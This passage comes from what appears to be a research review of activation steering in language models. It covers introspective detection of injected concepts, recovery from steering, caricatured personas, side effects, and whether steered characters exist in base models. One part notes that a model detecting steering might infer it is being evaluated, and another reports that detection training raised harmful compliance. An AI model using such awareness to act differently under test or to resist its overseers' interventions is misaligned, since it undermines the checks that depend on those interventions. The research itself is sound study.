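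Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that recovered at a substantial rate, but this adds little to the other evidence that steering weakens with size, because the model differs from the others in training as well as scale. The researchers also added the vector 41% of the way through this model but 59% of the way through the smaller Llama. They chose the earlier layer because the recoveries there were easier to interpret, and they suspect that steering earlier leaves more of the network to correct the disturbance. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* points out that Llama 3.3 70B was not a frontier model even when Meta released it in December 2024, and calls for resistance tests on larger models.

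The bigger limitation for characters is that all of the steering was toward unrelated topics. When a model answers a question about probability by writing about body positions, the mistake is plain from the text, but there is no such mistake to notice if it explains probability correctly in a character's unfamiliar voice. McKenzie and colleagues dropped the abstract features because models struggle to recognize steering with them as abnormal, and a character's outlook is closer to those features than to a topic like body positions. If models notice steering mostly by reading the text, they should recover less often from steering toward a well-made character than from steering toward an irrelevant topic.

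False statements about identity may be an exception, because an assistant that has just written that it was born in São Paulo has a specific false claim to retract. But Llama 3.3 70B denied being a language model in Lu and colleagues' steering test, and in another study it stayed honest or compassionate over several turns. Both results are compatible with the model recovering in a few percent of replies, which would be a minor nuisance to anyone steering it toward a character.

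### Detecting an injected concept

Other experiments test whether a model can detect steering before it has written anything that would reveal it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. On some trials Lindsey added the vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry", and on others nothing. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, because afterwards it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

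Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. But the explanation in the prompt seems to have helped a good deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 steered replies suggested detection. Ordinary steering is closer to this case, since nobody tells the model to expect it.

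Several groups have since repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used two of the largest, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mostly used Gemma 3 27B. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a stricter design with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. They steered the model only while it processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, then switched the steering off before asking about it. Because the model's own replies couldn't reveal the steering, it had to rely on traces left in its stored activations.

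| Model and condition | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B, depending on layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, depending on layer | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with refusal weakened | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
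| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, plain question | 0.3% | | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with an explanatory document | 39.9% | | 0.8% |

These rates aren't a fair way to rank the models, because the studies differ in steering strength, wording and scoring. For example, Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of their percentages, while the figures for Qwen2.5-Coder are the probabilities the model gave to answering yes. The low false-alarm rates matter more, since they show that steering causes most of the reports.

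The last four rows suggest that models often carry a signal of the injection that they don't report. Gemma's detection rate rose about sixfold when the researchers removed the direction that produces refusals, perhaps because training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate rose when the prompt included a document on how a model could have access to its earlier activations. The signal was strong in Qwen2.5-Coder's later layers, but the final two or three layers weakened it before it reached the output.

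*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traces how the signal arises in Gemma. Shortly after the injection point, many features each respond to a different kind of disturbance. Together they suppress a smaller set of later features that normally push the model to answer "No". The base model lacks this mechanism and claims injections about as often without steering as with it. In OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Some of the post-training that creates the assistant therefore also makes it better at reporting steering.

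### What the models detect

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) conclude that models may succeed in the original test because they are sensitive to any irregularity. The researchers added trials with no steering in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, the models couldn't reliably tell it apart from an injection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues in response that detecting an internal change can still count as introspection if the report depends on that change.

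For steering, it matters more whether the signal identifies what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald found that it mostly doesn't. When Qwen3 235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of what had been injected. Steering also made the model agree with some absurd suggestions. At one layer and strength, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injections more often than that at the same setting, so a bias toward agreement explains only part of the injection reports.

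Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, recognizing "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". But a list makes the task easier, and steering toward a concept may make the model favor that concept even if it hasn't detected anything. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) checked for this second effect in models that process images as well as text. In its main test, the model named the injected concept in 31.3% of trials, with three false alarms in 972. But of the models that followed the control instructions, only Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind.

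Other recent tests have been less favorable. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compared eight open models across twelve benchmarks and found that the models' reports of internal changes fell far short of usable detection. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) asked models to choose the best description of any change they noticed, and they did not report injected pain states. Models can thus detect internal changes in some settings, but not reliably enough to depend on this ability.

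### Whether detection brings resistance

A model that detects steering could in principle use this to correct its answer. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report when a concept had been injected into their activations. The best of them, Qwen 2.5 32B, was tested on concepts it had not seen in training. Its detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, with no false alarms, and it named 71.2% of the concepts correctly.

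Rivera and Africa then steered five of the models toward wrong answers to 150 factual questions. All five gave the wrong answer more often after the detection training than before it:

| Model | Wrong answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

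This doesn't show that detecting steering makes a model easier to steer, because some of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's apparent resistance was incoherence. Under the strongest steering, 55% of its replies were incoherent, and an incoherent reply can't contain the intended wrong answer. The trained model stayed fluent at the same strength, so its errors were easier to count. Even without steering, the training also raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with from 1% to 23%.

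The experiment shows that a model can reliably report an injected vector and still be steered by it. Rivera and Africa found that later layers gradually turn many different injected vectors toward one shared direction, which the model then reads out as a report. This process doesn't remove the original vector from the residual stream, so the vector keeps affecting every word. To resist, the network would have to cancel the vector or give it less weight, and they suggest this would need separate training.

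Examples from Claude also support this. With the vector for "ocean" added, one reply denied any injection and then said that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. With "amphitheaters", Claude Opus 4.1 first denied an injection, then wrote the word in the middle of a sentence and corrected itself with "wait, that's odd". The second case resembles the restarts in Llama 3.3 70B, because the model apparently noticed the steering only after it had affected the text. Lindsey doesn't count a case like this as successful detection, but it may be more useful for recovery, because the wrong word shows the model what to correct. A vague signal that something is unusual gives the model much less information about what to correct, especially if it guesses the wrong concept, such as "apple".

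*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* raises the possibility that noticing the steering may also make a model more likely to comply. This would be a particular problem for Anthropic's experiments on evaluation awareness, because a model that detected the steering could take it as a sign that it is being tested. There is no direct evidence that this has happened.

Moving a model away from the assistant character might also weaken its ability to detect steering. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma detected injections most reliably in its normal role as the assistant. When the researchers reframed the exchange as a conversation between two named characters, or as a scene from a story, it began to report injections that had not happened. The study changed the role through prompts rather than steering, so the same may not hold for a model steered toward another character.

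Llama 3.3 70B is the obvious model for testing whether detection and recovery are connected, because researchers have found signs of both in it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that it could tell steered from unsteered trials with 75.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but the document that helped Qwen lowered Llama's accuracy to 37.9%. Researchers could measure how often the model detects each of several hundred vectors and how often it recovers from the same vectors in the middle of an answer. If it recovered more often from the vectors it detected best, even among vectors with equally obvious effects on the text, that would be the first good evidence that internal detection helps a model resist steering.

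## The case that steering produces caricatures

Some critics think steering has never produced coherent characters in models of any size, so it hardly matters whether it still works on newer ones. They see Golden Gate Claude as a typical result, a model that kept returning to one subject and had no point of view of its own.

Unlike broken text, a caricature can be fluent and answer the question. A pirate who says "arr" in every sentence, for example, could score well on most of the tests used in steering studies. Most of the evidence that steering produces caricatures measures repetitive or irrelevant text, which is easier to grade than exaggeration, and nearly all of it comes from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

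One reason to expect exaggeration is that plain addition pushes the model in the same direction at every token, whatever the text is about. A model steered toward "sailor" gets that push even during a tax calculation, where a real sailor would have no reason to bring up the sea.

### A narrow range of strengths

Steering has no visible effect when it is too weak, and it makes the text repetitive or ungrammatical when it is too strong. The range in between can be very narrow. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with an SAE feature for the effects of coffee on health and had it continue the sentence "My favorite drink is". Without steering, the continuation named a margarita. At a strength of 5 it named coffee, at 6 it named hot tea and only then mentioned coffee, and at 8 grammatical errors began to appear.

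A feature for tennis changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at a strength of 2. Some other features had no visible effect below a strength of 10. Ronge and colleagues picked these examples to show what can go wrong, so we can't infer from them how often it does.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had earlier reported a wider usable range. It tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model did about as well as usual on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but its score fell sharply outside that range. Surprisingly, the range was the same for all 29 features.

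Defining the range this way has two problems. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature could leave the test score intact because it hardly affects the model. The score can also stay intact after the model has stopped writing sensibly. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward six traits, such as humorous and evil. For five of the six, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. The range in which a steered character can hold a conversation is therefore probably narrower than the range in which the model can still pass a multiple-choice test.

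### Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower

The most careful public attempt to reproduce the bridge demonstration, from November 2025, used Llama 3.1 8B and replaced the bridge with the Eiffel Tower. The experimenters found one clear Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of 32 and began by adding its direction at different strengths.

The right steering strength depended on the question. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

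They then measured the effect with *AxBench*'s three grades, each from 0 to 2. The best strength was about half the typical length of the activations at that layer. At this setting, over 400 prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The combined score was 0.44. The harmonic mean of those three averages would be higher:

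3 / (1/1.03 + 1/1.35 + 1/0.78) ≈ 1.0

The difference presumably arises because the experimenters scored each reply separately, so a zero on any grade made the reply's overall score zero. If so, many replies failed completely on at least one grade rather than being mediocre on all three.

The unsteered model scored 1.67 with a short system prompt to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. Its replies weren't natural either, since it seemed to mention the tower to satisfy a requirement, but they were fluent and answered the question.

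Several changes helped the steered model, but it still did worse than the model given a system prompt. Clamping the feature made the model mention the tower more than adding it did, with no loss of fluency. *AxBench* had found the opposite for Gemma models, so the better method may depend on the model or the concept. Penalizing repeated words and making the model's word choice less random reduced the loops.

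Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers was only slightly better than steering one. This is weak evidence against Templeton and colleagues' suspicion that steering needs extreme values when it changes one feature without the others that usually occur with it. The evidence is weak because the eight features may have been near-duplicates and the search for the best combination was noisy.

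Claude 3 Sonnet tolerated much stronger steering, for reasons that are unclear. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at five to ten times their highest natural value. For the Eiffel Tower feature, whose highest value was 4.77, that would mean roughly 25 to 50, but almost anything above 20 produced gibberish. Claude 3 Sonnet may have been more robust because it was larger, or its bridge feature may have been unusually good.

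The units could also explain much of the gap. In Llama, twice the feature's highest value came to about half the length of the activations, so the highest value was about a quarter of that length. If the bridge feature's highest value in Claude was a twentieth of the activations' length, ten times that value would also come to half. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

### Steering against a written instruction

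*AxBench* had reached a similar conclusion in January 2025. On Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, steering with SAE features scored about 0.2 out of 2, compared with about 0.9 for a written instruction in the prompt. If an instruction works better, steering seems a poor way to give a model a character.

Later methods have narrowed the gap. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* presents a method for removing incidental features of the examples, such as their subject or length, from the steering vector. The method compares examples of the target with examples of many other concepts. It finds directions along which the target's activations vary a lot and the others' vary little, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along those directions.

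To test this, the researchers deliberately built vectors from examples that were about 90% on related topics. An uncorrected vector lost 46% of its score, and the corrected one lost 12%. The result also suggests one source of caricature. If most of the examples of a sad character are about funerals, the uncorrected vector will bring funerals into unrelated answers.

| Model | Topics, instruction | Topics, corrected vector | Personality, instruction | Personality, corrected vector |
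|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.78 | 75.2 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.03 | 0.84 | 70.4 | 82.4 |

The instruction still scores higher than steering on topics, which are scored out of 2. On the Big Five personality traits, which are scored out of 100, steering scores clearly higher in these two models and about the same in Qwen3-8B (86.3 against 85.8). The researchers counted only settings that kept fluency and relevance above 85%, so broken text can't explain the result.

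Both comparisons have limits. The instruction was short, and a full personality description might have done better. The unsteered models already scored 66.9 and 60.7 on personality, so steering added 16 to 22 points to a fairly high trait level.

### Fifty behaviors, from neuroticism to Marie Curie

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on characters. It is an earlier version of *What Can We Actually Steer?* and covers 50 behaviors. Bas and Novak steered only Llama 3.1 8B, using the persona vectors method at one layer. For comparison, they gave written instructions to the same model and to a GPT-4 model. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100.

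| Category | Examples | Trait score, Llama with steering | Trait score, Llama with a written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior | Sycophancy, deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Albert Einstein | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style varied too much for an average to be useful. Steering worked well for double spacing, but it did worse than an instruction at making the model write in capital letters.

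Steering matched a written instruction when the target was a trait but did much worse when it was a character. *The Steerable Self*, a study of small Llama models, likewise found that adding vectors could raise or lower the Big Five traits, with judges' scores rising by about 25% at the best layer.

Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can change how a model speaks but can't supply what a particular person knows. A general shift in tone can make a model more neurotic, but to speak as Marie Curie it has to know about radium. The same model scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted to speak as them, so it had the knowledge, but the vector evidently failed to bring it into use.

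This may also explain why Lu and colleagues got better characters from Qwen 3 32B, since their prompts named the role and the network could fill in the details. Bas and Novak relied on the vector for the whole character. The models also differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a prompt and a vector together may work where a vector alone produces a few mannerisms.

Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models given instructions, and coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88. Bas and Novak report that steered models often lost track of the question and wrote only about the target behavior. The drop in relevance is probably the closest thing to a measure of caricature in this literature. However, these averages cover all trials, and coherence fell steadily as steering strength increased, so they may understate how well steering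 works at its best setting.

In a separate analysis of steering strength, Bas and Novak report that archetypes and style reached the highest peak scores and personality traits peaked lower, which seems inconsistent with the table. Public figures came last in both analyses, so that result is the most reliable. Using one layer for all 50 behaviors may have hurt the results for some more than others.

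Bas and Novak raise a problem that affects nearly every study of this kind. A judge model may give a trait a high score because it is easy to detect, and an exaggerated trait is easier to detect than a realistic one. Many of the responses behind the 90.8 for personality could therefore be caricatures. Researchers who choose the layer and strength that score highest with such a judge may be selecting for exaggeration without knowing it.

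The quality of the vector also affects how strongly a model can be steered. With few examples, the trait score peaked at a low strength, while vectors built from a hundred or more examples allowed stronger steering before the text collapsed. But the distance between the two sets of examples did not predict success across the 50 behaviors (r = −0.045), which conflicts with the finding in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that clear separation helps.

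### Broad targets and exact ones

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested how well steering works as targets become more specific. Each target came in three versions. For the trait of autonomy, the first required only that the reply express autonomy, the second that it present decisions as self-made, and the third that it use a particular expression, "self-authored". They also wrote targets for sentiment and for features of language, such as redundancy.

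The scores combine the target, the instruction and fluency on a scale from 0 to 4. These are the personality results, averaged over Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Broad trait | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Difference of averages | 2.82 | 3.05 | 0.07 |
| Trained steering vector | 2.90 | 3.31 | 1.23 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.17 | 3.43 | 3.49 |

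For personality, steering toward a manner of expression worked at least as well as steering toward the broad trait. This is encouraging for characters, since a character needs a particular manner. The decline came entirely at the last step, exact wording, where steering with a difference of averages had almost no effect and stronger steering generally didn't help.

Requiring one rare expression is a harsh test, and a character can be convincing without it. But a character depends on some exact facts, such as a name, a home town and an employer. If a vector can make a model sound independent without producing "self-authored", it might also make the model sound like a scientist without producing "radium". Bas and Novak's results for public figures are consistent with this.

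Xu and colleagues think the same effect helps explain why prompting did so well on *AxBench*. That benchmark took its targets from descriptions of SAE features, which are often very specific. On their broadest targets, steering could match or outperform an instruction, particularly when the instruction included no examples.

### Changes that nobody asked for

Steering toward one trait usually changes others. In an early example, Anthropic's 2024 study found that strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias raised Claude's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as intended, but also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature about immigration increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

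In a character, this looks like stereotyping. Opposition to abortion seems to be linked in the model to a set of other opinions, and steering toward one brings in the others. Many real people oppose abortion and favor immigration, and steering might have trouble producing a character who holds both views. The problem may not be specific to steering, though. In a small preliminary comparison, Anthropic found that prompts had side effects similar to those of feature steering. Both methods may draw on the same simplified picture of what such people believe.

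Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects much more thoroughly. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B toward about 50 behaviors each and scored every reply on 67 behaviors, using only steering strengths that left the text intact. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, so steering toward one behavior changed roughly 22 to 33 others on average.

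Most of these changes were small. Significant effects were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, although a few exceeded a full point. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects come from the steering directions rather than from disturbing the network in general.

About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or terser. Differences in length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern involves more than word count. This suggests that vectors for quite different behaviors partly push the model along the same axis. Strong steering away from the assistant had a somewhat similar effect, giving many different roles the same mystical voice. Two characters steered with such vectors might end up more alike than their descriptions are.

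The side effects are also hard to predict from the vectors. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in either direction, so it can't predict both results. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector's effect travels through later layers. Their method correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged as major, which could help researchers discard bad vectors before using them.

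### Steering fewer parts of the network

One reply is that the residual stream is a bad place to steer. A vector taken from the stream includes a lot of unrelated information, and adding the vector strengthens that too. Izawa and colleagues looked for the components that first produce the trait, concentrating on attention heads. Each layer has many heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one and add their output to the stream.

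In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three attention heads in a single layer contributed much more than the others for all six traits. Switching off these heads in Qwen, along with similar ones in two other layers, mostly removed a trait the model had been prompted to show, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed about the same. Written instructions therefore seem to work partly through the same heads that steering can act on.

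The researchers then steered only those three heads. They compared methods by the average trait score each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humor in Qwen, the usual method, steering the residual stream, scored 17.8, and steering the three heads scored 60.7. They ran two tests for each of the six traits. In one, they steered a neutral model toward the trait, and in the other, they prompted the model to show the trait and then steered it back toward neutral. Steering the heads was the best of five options in 11 of these 12 tests on Qwen and in 9 of 12 on Llama.

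This is good evidence that much of the lost coherence comes from where researchers steer rather than from a limit of the network, but it is weaker evidence about characters. Izawa and colleagues call these components "style modulation heads" because they mostly affect style and not factual content. That helps keep a model accurate when it is steered to be humorous, but a model playing Marie Curie needs the right facts as well as the right style. A fluent model could also still be a caricature if its style is exaggerated.

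The method may be harder to use on bigger models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B also have such heads, but they are spread over several layers. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger networks spread the function more widely, though these two models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture.

It also helps to steer fewer tokens, as the selective methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* do. Plain addition could reach similar trait scores on Llama 3.3 70B, but small changes in layer or strength made it much worse. The selective methods worked over a wider range of settings. So the narrow usable range is partly a fault of plain addition, at least for honesty and compassion.

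### A steered character over many turns

A caricature that is hard to spot in one reply might become obvious after ten. The many-turn experiments described so far tested topics, as in the 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, or traits, such as honesty and compassion in Llama 3.3 70B.

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) presents a method to keep a persona from fading or drifting, as often happens when a dialogue gets longer. The method simulates a conversation of several turns. At each turn, it pulls the model's internal state toward the answer the persona would give and away from a set of wrong answers. This targets the persona's opinions and not just its vocabulary, so it is closer to character steering than a vector for a topic or a mood is.

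Any such test needs a comparison with a written instruction, whose effect can also fade. *DIAL* (2026), which trains models to follow an instruction to a chosen degree, includes a test with ten requests in one conversation. When the instruction appeared only in the first turn, prompting scored 0.64 in the second turn and 0.20 in the tenth, almost as low as the 0.16 for a model with no instruction. The effect of a system prompt faded much less in the 20-turn test on Qwen3-8B. The two tests used different targets and scoring, so the placement of the instruction may not be the only cause of the gap.

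Longer tests can also give high scores to caricatures. In the 20-turn experiment, the share of replies that expressed the steered topic rose from 95% to 98% with the best steering method. That is excellent persistence, but a person who brought up the same topic in 98% of their replies would be a caricature. A test of character would have to check both that the model's opinions stay the same and that its mannerisms disappear when the conversation gives no reason for them.

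## Whether steering finds characters the network already has or creates them

Even if a steered character kept the same opinions through a long conversation, that wouldn't show where the character came from. The network may have already represented it and the vector only brought it out, or the vector may have forced the network into an unusual state that happens to produce character-like text. A reader couldn't tell which from the transcript, so the evidence has to come from inside the network and from its training history.

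### What the persona selection model predicts

According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If this is right, a chat model should represent characters much as the base model did, and the other characters may still be available.

The network seems to use one representation of sarcasm for both the people in its training text and the assistant. The Claude features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are strongly active on pre-training text in which humans show those traits. When researchers inject the same features into a chat model's activations, the assistant shows the traits too. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against the view that post-training builds the assistant from scratch, with representations unrelated to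 those for people in novels or on web forums.

Persona vectors show the same link. Anthropic's researchers broke the "evil" vector down into SAE features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, all of which respond to pre-training text about those things.

Marks and colleagues also discuss a stronger view, in which fine-tuning works like updating on evidence. A base model reading an unfinished text implicitly weighs hypotheses about who wrote it. Training the model on a particular reply then raises the weight of every hypothesis that predicted the reply. On this view, post-training adds no new characters. They think this is somewhat too strong, and the evidence they cite is mixed. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pre-training text, but in another, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain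 a new ability.

### Before and after post-training

The most direct test compares a base model with the chat model built from it. Lu and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 27B and found that the main directions along which role vectors differ were nearly identical in the two models. This suggests that the network already represented the difference between characters such as a bard and an analyst before it had any training as an assistant.

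However, the researchers recorded the base model's activations as it read role-plays written by the chat model, rather than its own. The result therefore shows that the base model recognizes differences between characters, but not that it can play them. Both networks also processed the same words, which probably made the match closer.

In a second test, Lu and colleagues had the base models write the text. They took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. Base models aren't trained to hold a conversation, so the researchers gave them openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and sampled 400 continuations of each at every steering strength.

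Steering toward the assistant produced more speakers with supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. Speakers more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and less curious.

This is better evidence than the matching directions because it shows that the axis already represented a helpful human in the base models. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant is based mainly on such people and acquired other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. But their figures come from labeling short continuations, so they don't show that a steered base model would remain the same consultant for several pages.

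The reverse experiment uses a base model's vectors to steer the chat model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, computed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during its pre-training. Because base models don't follow instructions reliably, the researchers described a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do in some situation.

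The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from early in pre-training still steered the finished chat model, so assistant training can't have created those directions. The vector for evil reached its full effect within about 12 billion tokens, but humor had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Some traits may have formed before the method could detect them, because it only works on a model that can already write coherent text.

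The directions changed a good deal afterwards, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the network considerably refined something it already had. Post-training, mainly the stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, weakened some of the vectors but didn't erase them. The results largely held in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on its chat version.

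Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested whether a base model represents evil in the same way in different kinds of text. They computed the vector from character descriptions, from dialogues and from stories, then tried each vector on all three. Without steering, the model scored between 1 and 2 out of 100 for evil, and the table shows how many points steering added:

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
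|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

All of these effects except the 3.7 are statistically significant. The vector from stories worked best on dialogues, as we would expect if the network uses one representation for a villain it narrates and a villain whose lines it writes. But the effects are modest, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds for whole characters as well as traits.

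In several studies cited by Marks and colleagues, SAEs trained on a base model's activations worked well on the chat model. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o came from such an SAE. If post-training had reorganized the network's concepts, these SAEs should reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly.

### Steering as a change in who the model expects

If a network already represents many possible speakers, steering might work by changing how likely it takes each of them to be. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula. In their account, a model starts with a prior belief about whether a persona is speaking. Examples of the persona's answers in the prompt add evidence for it. Steering changes the prior itself, by the same amount whatever the prompt contains:

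log-odds of the persona = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting belief, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The researchers estimated b and the constants a, γ and α from the model's answers. The exponent makes each further example count for less than the one before. Log-odds convert to a probability as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose the starting belief is −4 in log-odds, a probability of 1.8%. Steering that adds 2 raises the probability to 12%, and examples that add 3 raise it to 27%. Together they raise it to 73%. Two interventions that each look weak can therefore make the persona likely when combined, and a small change in either has a large effect when the probability is near 50%.

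Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so steering that only made the model more agreeable would not have looked like success. The researchers gave the model up to 128 examples and varied the steering strength.

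The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior at steering strengths not used to fit it, and 0.97 with the number of examples needed for the persona to take over.

These results fit the idea that prompts and steering change a single belief about the speaker, but two unrelated mechanisms that each made the persona's answer more likely could also add up in log-odds. A high correlation is weaker evidence when the curves are smooth and the fit has four adjustable constants. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show whether the model would go on to speak like a narcissist.

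The formula broke down at high steering strengths. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the activations then leave the region where the belief has meaning. They also note that if a model doesn't represent a concept, no amount of steering should make it believe in that concept. This prediction is useful because a vector that created a character the model didn't already represent would refute it.

### States that no text produces

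The main objection is that a steering vector can push activations to values that no text would produce. The intervention might then create a character that has no counterpart in the network's normal operation.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely puts a model in a state that no prompt could produce. Earlier work had shown that two different prompts almost never give a network the same activations. A model has a limited number of possible prompts, so the states they produce are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a vector moves the activations off one of these points, and the probability of landing exactly on another is zero. The proof covers vectors computed as differences between average activations, as well as random vectors. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's state at one token will almost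 surely fail to match it at the next.

They also looked for matching prompts in three small models, using an "evil" persona vector in one test. An algorithm worked backwards from the activations to the prompt, one token at a time. It recovered every original prompt without steering, but with steering it found no match even for the first token. The closest prompt was usually the original question, to which the unsteered model gave an ordinary answer.

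The proof rules out only exact matches, so it applies even to a vector too weak to change a single word. Two different prompts that ask for an economist also produce different activations, yet both can bring out an economist. It matters more whether some prompt comes close in the respects that later layers use, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. The backward search also assumed that the matching prompt had the same length as the original, so it couldn't have found a longer prompt that described an evil character before asking the question. Other searches that allowed longer prompts also found no match.

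Mishra and colleagues disagree with Bigelow and colleagues, arguing that examples and steering work differently inside the network even when they lead to similar answers. Both groups could be right, because Bigelow's belief formula predicts the network's answers, while Mishra's proof is about its exact internal states.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) offer a more useful standard in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that common interventions, including differences of averages and SAEs, move activations away from their natural distribution. They call this shift harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

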